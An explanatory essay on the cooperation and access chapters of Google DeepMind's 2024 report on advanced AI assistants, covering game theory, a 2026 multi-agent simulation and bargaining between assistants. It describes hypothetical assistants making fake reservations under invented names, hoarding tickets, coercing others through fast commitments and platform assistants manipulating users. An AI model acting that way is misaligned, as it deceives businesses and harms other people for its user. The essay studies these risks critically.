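# Cooperation and Access in Google DeepMind's "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" (2024)

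## The report and the problem of many assistants acting at once

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* is a book-length report on AI systems that plan and carry out tasks for the people who use them. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, released it on 19 April 2024. Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling led the work. The report has 57 authors, 52 of whom listed a Google affiliation. Gabriel is a philosopher who has worked at DeepMind since 2017, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*.

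Many of the report's twenty chapters, such as those on safety, privacy and trust, deal with one person and one assistant, while chapters 14 and 15 deal with whole populations. Edward Hughes, Geoff Keeling, Allan Dafoe and Iason Gabriel wrote chapter 14, "Cooperation", about what may happen when huge numbers of assistants act for different people at once. The dangers they name include collective action problems, coercion through commitments and runaway chain reactions. A. Stevie Bergman, Renee Shelby and Gabriel wrote chapter 15, "Access and Opportunity", about people who have no assistant, or a poor one, while others have a good one.

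Gabriel and colleagues define an advanced AI assistant as an AI agent that people address in ordinary language and whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more areas of life, in line with what that user expects. "Agent" here means a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them with some independence in pursuit of a goal, whereas a calculator or a translation program performs its task in a predetermined way. In the report's example, an assistant books dinner. It asks the user about cuisine, place and time, checks the calendar for clashes, searches the web, offers some options and then fills in the restaurant's online form. The user still sets the goals, and the user's expectations limit how the assistant may pursue them, so it ought to check before trying something the user would find surprising.

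Two choices in this definition matter later. First, it depends on what developers intend the system to do, so an assistant that sends the wrong email is still an assistant, though a malfunctioning one. Second, it contains no moral test. The report leaves morality out deliberately, because people reasonably disagree about what assistants should be allowed to do. The definition also mentions nobody except the user, so a system can satisfy it while making life worse for everyone else.

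### Alignment among four parties

The report brings in people other than the user through its account of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right goals or values. Researchers have often treated alignment as a relation between one AI system and one person or group. In chapter 5, Gabriel and Keeling count four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society, which includes non-users. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at the expense of another. For instance, a developer might profit by manipulating users into dependence, or a state might restrict users too heavily in the name of national security. The authors write that assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal", and the case that matters most for chapters 14 and 15 is an assistant that serves its user at society's expense.

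Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who co-wrote the report, gave an example in an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*. A user makes a perfectly proper request for a quiet restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The assistant books a table, then makes fifty more reservations under invented names so that the room will be empty. The user gets a quiet evening, but the restaurant loses business and other diners can't get a table.

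That case is easy to judge. Most conflicts between a user and everyone else are harder, and judging them depends largely on what "disproportionately" means. The report accepts that an assistant may be partial to its user, since partiality is a large part of what makes it an assistant. It does not specify how much partiality is too much, but says the standard should come from laws, rights and principles that a society reaches through fair deliberation. No society has yet reached detailed principles for AI assistants this way, so for now the four-party account is more useful for finding conflicts than for settling them. Gabriel has kept working on this problem in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), written with Keeling, which treats alignment as the fair treatment of different parties' claims.

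The four-party account examines assistants one at a time, but harm can also arise when many act at once. In *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, the blog post that announced the report, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) described thousands of assistants that try to book the same service for their users at the same moment and crash the booking system. Unlike the assistant that invents fifty diners, each of these makes one ordinary booking, and the harm comes from their number. The general question, which Hughes and his co-authors call the cooperative AI problem in chapter 14, is how to ensure that AI agents, each aligned with its own user, together benefit both individuals and society.

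### Rita and Robert

Chapter 14 introduces the problem with an example. Rita and Robert plan to eat together tonight, and each has asked an assistant to find a restaurant. Rita's assistant has a record that she loves Japanese food, and Robert's has a record that he prefers Italian. The assistants could share this information and settle on fusion cooking, but Rita might not want Robert to know what she likes. If the town has only a sushi restaurant and a pizza restaurant, the assistants could roll dice, or one could try to persuade the other or promise Robert's choice next time. The faster assistant could also book a split second before the other and insist on that booking.

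The story adapts a classic problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the original, two people want to spend an evening together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Suppose that Rita and Robert would each rather eat together at the restaurant they like less than eat alone. Their evening then illustrates two basic terms. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If both are heading for sushi, Robert gains nothing by going for pizza alone, so sushi together is an equilibrium. Pizza together is another. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from eating apart to eating together is a Pareto improvement, whichever restaurant they choose. Moving from shared sushi to shared pizza is not, because it makes Rita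 worse off.

The other two basic terms are "cooperate" and "defect". To cooperate is to accept some disadvantage to oneself for the group's benefit, and to defect is to decline to do so. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver who blocks the cars behind while waiting for a parking space. The driver would gladly let them by if none of them would take the space when it comes free. A driver who goes past and takes it has defected, and because the waiting driver can foresee this, everyone stays stuck.

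Hughes and Dafoe worked on both documents, and chapter 14 uses the 2020 paper's list of four things cooperation requires: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

Understanding means being able to predict the consequences of one's own actions and what the other party will do, which usually requires some grasp of the other's preferences and beliefs. Rita's assistant cannot look for a good compromise if it has no idea what Robert likes. Ignorance can do damage even when interests barely conflict. Dafoe and colleagues describe two researchers choosing a topic. Both want to work together, but one also has a strong favourite among the topics. If the other, who cares only about collaborating, guesses that favourite wrongly, both lose. Privacy makes understanding harder for assistants, since a user may have good reasons to keep a preference hidden.

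When guessing is not enough, the parties can communicate, provided they have enough common ground to interpret each other's messages. Little more is needed if they want exactly the same thing, but when their interests diverge, each has a reason to mislead. For example, Robert's assistant could say that he cannot stand raw fish, and Rita's would have to decide whether to believe it. If it habitually disbelieved such claims, both users would lose the agreements that honest messages make possible. Each assistant also has to communicate with its own user, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* asks how Rita and Robert should be kept up to date during the negotiation.

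Commitment means binding oneself to a course of action in a way the other party can see and believe. "Sushi tonight, pizza next week" is a fair bargain only if Robert has reason to believe that pizza will follow next week. Dafoe and colleagues stress that perfect information does not remove this problem, because two parties may understand each other completely and still have no reason to trust a promise that the other will later have reason to break. They separate unconditional commitments, such as booking the table, from conditional ones, such as "I will do this if you do that". Conditional commitments are harder to construct but can achieve more. The power to bind oneself can also be used against the other party, as when an assistant books first and then insists.

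"Institutions" here means the rules that structure behaviour, from unwritten conventions and norms to contracts, courts and constitutions. If friends in Rita and Robert's circle always take turns, the assistants can apply that custom without negotiating. Chapter 14 adds a question that the 2020 paper did not put this way: which existing conventions should an assistant have the power to change? If two assistants replace turn-taking with first come, first served, they change a small social rule, possibly without either user noticing.

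Dafoe and colleagues see situations of pure conflict as the exception. They point to a catalogue of the simplest games, in which two players have two options each. Ranking each player's preferences over the outcomes gives 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. This count supports their view, though it does not show how often each kind of game occurs in life. They also warn that successful cooperation can harm outsiders. Sellers who cooperate to fix a price benefit while their customers lose, so a Pareto improvement for the cooperating parties may leave other people worse off.

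### From one assistant to a population

The chapter's main theoretical claim is that aligning one assistant and achieving cooperation among many are different kinds of problem. Hughes and his co-authors describe the first, in what they admit is a caricature, as constrained optimisation. The assistant maximises a quantity set by the user's goals, within limits set by society's values, which developers write in directly or the system learns from human feedback. They describe cooperation as a problem in dynamical systems, the study of how interacting parts change over time.

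The chapter has no formulas, but the contrast between one assistant and many can be expressed in notation. A lone assistant has to find the permitted action *a* that maximizes its user's benefit *u*(*a*). With *n* assistants, the first user's benefit becomes *u*₁(*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ), because it depends on what all the assistants do. The best choice of *a*₁ therefore depends on the other assistants' actions, which change in response to *a*₁. An equilibrium is a list of actions at which these changes can stop. There may be several, as there are for Rita and Robert, and some may be worse than others for everyone. Where a population ends up depends on where it starts and on how people and assistants react to one another. Constraints on each assistant change which actions are permitted, but they do not by themselves select the better equilibrium.

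Dafoe and colleagues had made a similar distinction in 2020. They called alignment a "vertical" problem between a person and the machine that serves them, and cooperation a "horizontal" problem among several people whose preferences all count. On this view, solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. If Rita and Robert disagree, and each has an assistant that shares their aims exactly, the assistants will disagree too.

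Four-party alignment would shrink the problem of chapter 14 but leave a problem of coordination. User-aligned assistants faithfully pursue their own user's interests whatever the effect on others. Assistants aligned in the fuller, four-party sense would also give proper weight to society's interests, so they would not invent fifty diners, and they would pass up many of the gains that come from defecting. But they still might not know what other assistants are about to do, so thousands of considerate assistants could still crash a booking system. Two agents can also want the same outcome, know that they both want it, and still miss it because each doubts that the other will go first.

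### Method and limits

Chapters 14 and 15 consist of argument, thought experiments and earlier findings from fields such as economics, game theory and sociology, with no new experiments. Gabriel and colleagues call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". It is sociotechnical because they study the technology together with its users and the society around it, and speculative because much of the technology did not yet exist in 2024. They chose not to wait for it because of an old dilemma in technology policy: by the time the effects of a technology are plain, it may be too late to change them.

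"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" acknowledges that it belongs to one moment and cannot foresee every risk. Subject experts wrote most of it, so the authors expect blind spots. They name two remedies they had not applied: participatory research with the people affected, and experiments to clarify the report's "empirical conjectures". Hughes and his co-authors consider it infeasible to capture assistants' effects on a whole society through small controlled experiments alone. They ask for continuous measurement after release, with particular attention to those most affected, including non-users. The same caution applies to a laboratory result that seems to support their claims.

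The authors' employer, Google, also sells the technology. Hendrix recounts that less than a month after the report's publication, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented AI agents as central to the company's plans. In March 2025, Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* listed several products that can act for a user. Gabriel told Hendrix that developers have a privileged view of what is coming and a responsibility that goes with it. Vallor said in the same conversation that commercial incentives in AI do not match the outcomes people want. Both points are fair. TIME's profile *Iason Gabriel* (2024) called the report perhaps the most comprehensive look from inside a leading AI company at the limits that autonomous systems need. The report counts developers' gains at the expense of users or society as misalignment. Readers can check the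 reasoning in the two chapters without trusting Google, but they are less able to tell what its researchers may have left out, and the report offers no independent test for omissions.

In 2024 most of this concerned a future technology. By August 2025 agents were already on sale, and the report's three lead authors, Gabriel, Keeling and Manzini, were writing about them with the sociologist James Evans. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025) called for tests under realistic conditions, common technical standards so that agents can work together, and possibly "regulatory agents" that monitor other agents. An opinion piece in Undark (March 2026) described agents that make phone calls, file work orders and open cryptocurrency wallets, as well as Moltbook, a chatroom for AI agents only. Researchers can now put real assistants together and observe how they behave.

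## Collective action problems and runaway feedback

Assistants can each serve their own users well yet leave all of those users worse off. Gabriel and Manzini's example of a booking system that crashes is a simple case. If thousands of assistants spread their requests over a few minutes, the system could handle them all. But an assistant that waits while the others rush may find the last place gone, so each has a reason to rush. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but each gains by defecting while others cooperate.

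The assistant that Vallor described to Hendrix, which makes fifty fake reservations to keep a restaurant quiet, at first helps its user and harms everyone else. If other diners' assistants did the same, fake bookings would fill every restaurant and the first user would struggle to get a table too. Hughes and his co-authors point to software that already buys tickets in bulk for resale, at the expense of ordinary buyers. A fan's assistant could do something similar on a small scale by buying six tickets to be sure of two. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions that programs collecting training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting sites that some of the sites went down.

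### The public goods game

A standard game models these cases. Each of *n* players has one unit and either contributes it to a common pot or keeps it. The pot doubles, and every player gets an equal share. If *c* players contribute, everyone receives 2*c*/*n*, and those who kept their unit still have it as well.

With 64 players, each gets 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. If 63 contribute and one does not, the defector gets 2 × 63/64 + 1, or about 2.97, while the others get about 1.97 and hardly notice the loss. Whatever the others do, a player who contributes gives up 1 and gets back only 2/64, or about 0.03, so defecting is always better by about 0.97. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. Each assistant has then made the best choice for its user, given what the others did, but each user has 1 instead of 2.

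In a group of four, a contribution returns 0.5 to the player who makes it. A lone defector gets 2.5 and leaves the others with 1.5 instead of 2, which they will notice. A player still gains by defecting in a single round, but over many rounds the others can respond by withholding their own contributions. That threat is much weaker among 64 players, because one defection barely changes the total.

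### Three games and 512 users

Willis and colleagues had language models devise strategies for this game and two others. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes to preventing a disaster, and anyone who does not contribute keeps 1. In the common resource game, players harvest a shared stock such as a forest. The stock grows back completely if everyone harvests with restraint, but is destroyed in one round if everyone takes twice that amount.

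Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, each wrote strategies in words and then turned them into code. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. The prompts produced 9,216 strategies. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and after each round a player learned only how many others had cooperated.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In each generation, every user played at least four games, in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared earnings with another user picked at random. The more the other user had earned relative to them, the more likely they were to adopt that user's model and attitude. Chance still played a large part, since users copied equally successful peers half the time. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times, for 2,000 generations each,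 and averaged the results from the last 100 generations.

The outcome measure was welfare efficiency, which places a group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible total (0%) to the highest (100%).

| Game | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
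| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The percentages mean different things in different games. In the public goods game, efficiency is the share of possible contributions that players made, so 4% means that nearly everyone defected. In the collective risk game, the lowest total comes when a group misses the threshold by one contributor and wastes everyone else's contributions. Efficiency would be about 24% if all 64 players defected, so at 23% the simulated groups did slightly worse than if nobody had contributed. In the common resource game, 15% means that players harvested about 2.4 times the original stock over 20 rounds, out of a possible 10.5 times.

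Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better partly because some contained only cooperators. If half of all users are collective, about one in sixteen groups of four will contain only collective users. Those users earn a lot, and others copy them. A group of 64 almost never contains only collective users.

In the public goods game, however, the columns differ in both group size and the return on each contribution, which shrinks as players are added. Some shared benefits, such as a fireworks display, do not shrink as the audience grows. The smaller return cannot fully explain why large groups failed, because they also failed in the collective risk game, where the reward for avoiding disaster is 2 each at any group size.

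The set-up left out much of what helps people cooperate. Players were anonymous, could not communicate and had only two actions. The models were small and ran with little reasoning to save money, and the simulated users had no brand loyalty or switching costs. Willis and colleagues therefore present the results as signs of risk, not forecasts. Varying the number of games per generation changed little, while stronger copying generally left fewer collective users. The finding that large groups do worse held in both checks, but it applies to assistants that cannot recognise or talk to one another.

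### Constraints, norms and mediators

Some collective action problems have a legal solution. Hughes and his co-authors give the example of the rule that people must pay for goods in a shop, which developers can build into an assistant as a limit on its behaviour. A regulator would impose such limits, or developers would agree on them, with penalties to stop any provider from gaining an advantage by letting its assistants defect.

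The public goods game gives an idea of how large the penalties must be. Among 64 players, a player gains 0.97 by defecting, so a fine of 1 is enough if the regulator catches every defector. If it catches one in five, the fine must be nearly 5. Without penalties, careful developers could lose users to less careful competitors. In the simulated groups of 64, selfish GPT-5.4 Mini strategies ended up with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game.

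Rules of this kind work when someone can specify the forbidden act in advance, like buying more than a set number of tickets or giving a restaurant a false name. Hughes and his co-authors doubt that anyone could write such rules for harder cases, such as whether to pay for a neighbourhood fireworks show that is visible from the street, or how far each country should give up polluting energy. What is reasonable in these cases depends on what others are doing.

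For these cases, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* calls for assistants that learn social norms, apply them to unfamiliar situations and keep up as the norms change. Custom and concern for reputation restrain people's self-interest, but an assistant may act without either. Current designs make this harder. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* that developers still build many assistants around one person. The standard chat format has a single "user" role, and training commonly reduces human feedback to one overall score, with no separate place for people who want different things.

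The collective prompts in the simulation are only a rough stand-in for a norm, but they show that giving different models the same instruction to cooperate does not make them behave alike. In four-player public goods games, Gemini's typical collective strategy was close to cooperating only if all three other players had just cooperated, while Claude's and GPT's were closer to cooperating if at least one had. In the common resource game, groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's collective strategies reached only 50% efficiency, while Claude's and GPT's did well. In the collective risk game, the collective strategies contributed too much. Once half the group has contributed, further contributions are wasted, and a player who defects then earns more without hurting anyone.

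Norms also need enough followers. Claude's and GPT's results in the public goods game fell sharply when the collective share of a group was around 40%. Hughes and his co-authors hope that assistants could help reach this critical mass by strengthening loose ties between people who would cooperate if they knew of one another.

The third remedy in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* is to use assistants as mediators. Users could volunteer information so that networked assistants could route cars around congestion, or run household appliances when green electricity is plentiful. Mediators could also help groups find political agreement, and later research has tested this. In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published the Habermas Machine, a system in which one language model drafts statements for a group and another predicts how strongly each member will endorse them. Members criticise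 the drafts and the system revises them. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), just over 56% of participants preferred its statements. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the system outperformed human mediators and left groups less divided, and that the researchers replicated these findings with a demographically representative British sample.

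*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* discusses critics such as Volpe, who object that a system built to maximise consensus may work against deliberation. A more basic limit for collective action is that people can endorse a statement without giving anything up. Sixty-four people can agree that everyone should contribute, but unless the agreement binds them, each can still gain 0.97 by keeping their unit. The Habermas Machine is good evidence that AI can help people understand one another and find common ground, but not that they will then act on it.

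Mediation also takes people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops, and explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save time, but it raises again the question of whose interests each representative serves.

### Loyalty to the user

All three remedies may require an assistant to do less for its user than it could. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue for assistants that act exclusively in their users' interests. They are mainly concerned that a platform company could use its assistant to watch people closely, steer them towards products it favours and make it hard for them to leave. The company could also use alignment techniques to enforce its own rules on users, legitimate or not. If an assistant does less for its users for the good of society,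 they have little way of knowing whether society or the company benefits.

Legal writers raise related objections. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that a developer who imposes its own idea of harmlessness, or gives an assistant secret instructions, may violate the duty of loyalty the law places on anyone who acts for another. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) describes that duty as a ban on putting one's own interests, or a third party's, ahead of the beneficiary's. Read strictly, the ban would count against a developer whose assistants gave up their users' benefits to help strangers.

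Hughes and his co-authors had already argued that assistants should not do everything a user wants, because purely user-aligned ones would give many people a powerful way to pursue their own interests without the usual social checks. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their advocates would not solve collective action problems, but say that the advocates would not necessarily make them worse. The two sides partly differ in what they compare loyal assistants with. Kapoor and colleagues compare them with assistants that companies control, while Hughes and his co-authors compare them with people who act for themselves, more slowly and in view of their neighbours. Loyal assistants could be better than company-controlled ones but still worse than people acting for themselves.

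The public goods game suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. If one assistant contributes while the other 63 defect, its user gets 0.03 instead of 1 and has good reason to complain of disloyalty. If a rule makes all 64 assistants contribute, every user gets 2 instead of 1. Loyalty is therefore a strong argument against restraint by a single company, but a much weaker one against common rules that users can inspect. Kapoor and colleagues themselves propose independent clearinghouses that would handle transactions between assistants and watch for fraud, collusion and harm to outsiders.

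### The flash crash and the way back

Some failures are what Hughes and his co-authors call runaway processes, in which a change reinforces itself through the reactions of many interacting agents. For example, if a booking site slows down and every assistant resends its request, the site slows further and the assistants send still more requests.

"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" uses the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as its main example of runaway feedback. According to the paper, US share indices began to fall at 2.32 pm, lost a trillion dollars by 2.47 and recovered most of it within another twenty minutes. The paper says that many experts blame automated trading, and that the cycle ended only when a circuit breaker paused the market.

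The official report, by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, is more specific. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length. At 2.32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This allowed feedback, because when falling prices made other traders buy and sell faster, volume rose and so did the program's sales target. By 2.45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and waiting offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

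At 28 seconds past 2.45, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed. But the pause covered only that futures contract, and some individual shares kept falling. Between 2.40 and 3.00, traders completed more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2.40 levels.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, worsened the crash but did not cause it. The official report relied partly on their early analysis, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Together they support Hughes and colleagues' warning about the danger of interacting algorithms, but it is too simple to say that a single circuit breaker rescued the market.

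A circuit breaker interrupts the reactions that feed a runaway process. The SEC, quoted in IT Brew's *the flash crash of 2010 offers warning as ai automates* (2025), explained that a pause lets traders reconsider and algorithms reset. Under the US market-wide breakers, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% or 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls by 20%. These breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020. They depend on a number to watch, an operator with the power to stop everyone, and traders who can tolerate a delay. A booking site can do something similar by putting requests in a queue, but no single operator can pause assistants that apply for jobs, negotiate rents and send messages across thousands of services. A pause also leaves incentives unchanged, so players in the public goods game would face the same payoffs when they resumed.

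Speed matters because cooperation may be harder to restore than to lose. Suppose that in the 64-player game cooperators shun defectors, and a defector shunned by everyone loses 1. Defecting gains 0.97, so cooperation holds. If the penalty drops to 0.95, players do better by defecting and cooperation collapses. Now suppose a tenth of the players keep cooperating on principle. Raising the penalty back to 1 does not restore cooperation, because only a tenth of the group is left to shun defectors and a defector loses just 0.1. The penalty for being shunned by everyone would have to reach about 9.7 before players did better by cooperating again.

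Hughes and his co-authors call this pattern hysteresis and suspect that human cooperation follows it. *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014) reports it in simulated populations that played a public goods game with punishment. The researchers slowly raised the return on contributions and then lowered it again. Near the tipping point, the level of cooperation depended on whether the return was rising or falling. Simulated players are weak evidence about whole societies, but if societies follow the same pattern, intervening early is far easier than restoring cooperation later.

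### Doubt, monitoring and recall

Hughes and his co-authors call the cooperative AI problem "wicked", a term from planning theory for problems that people can solve only by trying something and correcting it. They therefore want continuous measurement after release and scepticism about safety claims made before it. For the same reason, they say regulators may need the power to make a developer roll back an assistant, much as aircraft manufacturers have to recall faulty products. They also recommend aviation's "just culture", in which people report mistakes openly so that others can learn from them.

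Vallor told Hendrix that trial and error is acceptable only where little is at stake, as with restaurant bookings, and not in hospitals or the power grid. In the same interview, Gabriel suggested rules of interaction, possibly including turn-taking, for assistants that compete for something like a hospital appointment.

Tests before release can do more than they could in 2024. Willis and colleagues, of King's College London and Google DeepMind, have published a test suite that any developer can use to run games with hundreds of assistants following different users' instructions. These tests can show that a model's strategies fail in large groups, which reduces the need for monitoring. Some monitoring is still necessary because the tests can't show how real users will choose and instruct their assistants.

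Rollback also has difficulties. Recalls are designed for faulty products, but a runaway process may arise from interactions between several companies' assistants that each work as intended, so a regulator would have to decide which to withdraw. The assistants that Kapoor and colleagues favour might run on users' own computers, where a developer could not easily withdraw them. And if cooperation is subject to hysteresis, restoring an earlier version of the software will not by itself restore earlier habits of cooperation.

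## Bargaining between assistants

When two assistants negotiate directly, each can identify the other and respond to what it does, so neither has the anonymity that makes defecting easy in a group of 64. The main risk is that one side forces its preferred deal on the other.

Hughes and his co-authors expect competing companies to offer many different assistants, leading to an arms race in commitment in which the most successful assistants, from a user's point of view, are those that commit "the fastest and the hardest". If Rita's assistant books a sushi restaurant before Robert's has replied, Robert can go along with it, stay at home, or bypass the assistants and call Rita. Hughes and his co-authors say he may experience this as coercion, because his options have narrowed. If it keeps happening, he may come to trust Rita less, and neither of them may realise that an assistant is to blame.

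"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" holds that the harm from commitment depends on the setting, and that commitment is not bad in itself. If Rita and Robert are friends choosing a restaurant, the harm may be small. It would be more serious if they were elected representatives who divided public money between education and social care and left the details to their assistants.

### When commitment helps and when it coerces

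The chapter gives no payoffs, but the claim can be tested with simple numbers. Suppose meeting for sushi is worth 3 to Rita and 2 to Robert, meeting for pizza is worth 2 to her and 3 to him, and failing to meet is worth 0 to both. If the assistants cannot communicate, one equilibrium is for each to choose at random, with a 60% chance of picking its own user's favourite. The probability that both pick sushi is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the probability that both pick pizza is the same. The friends therefore meet 48% of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 1.2.

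Hughes and his co-authors illustrate coercion with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Suppose each driver gets a payoff of 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4.

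| What happens | Restaurant game (Rita, Robert) | Chicken (first driver, second driver) |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose at random, at the equilibrium odds | 1.2, 1.2 | 2, 2 |
| Rita or the first driver commits first | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |
| They share the gains (by a coin flip, or by both swerving) | 2.5, 2.5 | 3, 3 |
| Both commit to getting their own way | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the restaurant game, Rita's commitment makes both friends better off than choosing at random. In chicken, a driver who commits gains 1 compared with both swerving, while the other loses 2, so the total falls from 6 to 5. But both swerving is not an equilibrium, because each driver would do better by going straight while the other swerves. Without a custom or agreement to swerve, the drivers may choose at random and crash a quarter of the time. Commitment raises the total from 4 under random choice to 5, but the other driver gets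 1 instead of 2.

A loss of options is therefore too broad a test of coercion. A better test is whether the commitment leaves the other party worse off than if nobody had committed. In chicken it does, whether the alternative was guesswork or a coin flip. In the restaurant game, Robert gains 0.8 compared with guesswork but loses 0.5 compared with a coin flip. Friends with a fair custom, such as taking turns, have the most reason to worry about a fast assistant. If Rita's assistant commits first ten times in a row, she gets 30 and Robert gets 20, whereas taking turns would have given them 25 each.

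Speed also stops being an advantage when both assistants have it. Suppose they are equally fast, and with probability *x* both book their own user's favourite restaurant before either sees the other's booking. Each user's expected payoff is then 2.5 × (1 − *x*). This is better than guesswork as long as *x* is below 52%, so users may have good reason to join the race even though it often leaves the two friends in different restaurants. A coin flip would be better for both of them whenever *x* is above zero.

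*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses such "commitment races" and warns that a commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions over to AI agents completely. The paper's extreme example is the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, built to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Robert's phone call to Rita protects him from her assistant, but it also weakens any commitment her assistant can make.

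### Programs that read each other

Commitment can also support cooperation if it is conditional. The simplest demonstration uses the prisoner's dilemma, a collective action problem with two players. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 1. As in the public goods game, each player does better in a single round by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players both defect and get 2 each.

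Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, modified the game so that each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both cooperate and get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program detects the difference and defects, so the player who switched gets at most 2. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium. Defecting is no longer an advantage because the other player's choice now depends on the program one submits.

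The method also works in chicken. A program that swerves for an identical program and otherwise goes straight gives both drivers 3, and a driver who submits a different program against it gets at most 1. Tennenholtz proved more generally that program equilibria can produce any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them down to. In chicken that minimum is 1, so the outcome in which one driver gets 4 and the other gets 1 also qualifies. In the restaurant game, sushi and pizza both qualify. Cooperation is therefore possible, but the assistants still have to decide whose favourite to write into the program.

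*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a way to limit the damage from that kind of dispute without settling it. In its example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a representative to decide what to do. If both send soldiers to claim it, they fight a war and each gets a payoff of −3. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

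The countries can improve on this by jointly changing their instructions. Each representative must now either send an unarmed leader to claim the desert or hold back, and must treat a clash between two leaders as being as bad as war. To the representatives, the new game looks like the old one, so they should play it the same way. But when both claim the desert, nobody fights, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The other outcomes are worth the same as before. For example, if each representative claims the desert a quarter of the time, the old instructions lead to war in one case in sixteen and give each country an average of 0.75, while the new ones give an average of 1.

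Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, because neither country can end up worse off however the representatives play. Hughes and his co-authors cite it as a reason to think people could gain by delegating decisions to assistants. But each country must be able to see the other's instructions and know they are binding, since otherwise an army could march on an unarmed opponent. The representatives must also play two games with the same structure in the same way.

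The countries could instead agree on a fair outcome, but they may disagree about what would happen without an agreement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of chicken. If each driver expects the other to swerve, each expects a payoff of 4, and no agreement can give both of them that much. Each driver also has a reason to claim to expect 4 as a bargaining tactic. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this dispute because it helps regardless of which driver is right.

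### From theory to language models

Tennenholtz's program is a few lines long, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, its instructions and often some randomness. Nobody can work out what the model will do in a negotiation by reading its weights. Exact matching is also fragile, since one extra blank line would make two otherwise identical programs defect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes a looser version, in which language models interpret each other's policies approximately.

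Another option is for the assistant to write a short program to act for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand such programs. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Newer models may do better, but Tennenholtz's proof assumes certainty, which a model that is wrong one time in eight cannot provide.

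These commitments can fail even when an assistant reads the code correctly. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that they run into trouble when part of the code is hidden or when someone can change it after inspection. Most assistants run on a company's servers, where the company can hide code or change it. Safe Pareto improvements work only if an assistant bargains over a harmless clash exactly as it would over a disastrous one, and language models are sensitive to small changes in wording. If an assistant becomes bolder because it can tell that the clash is harmless, the guarantee fails.

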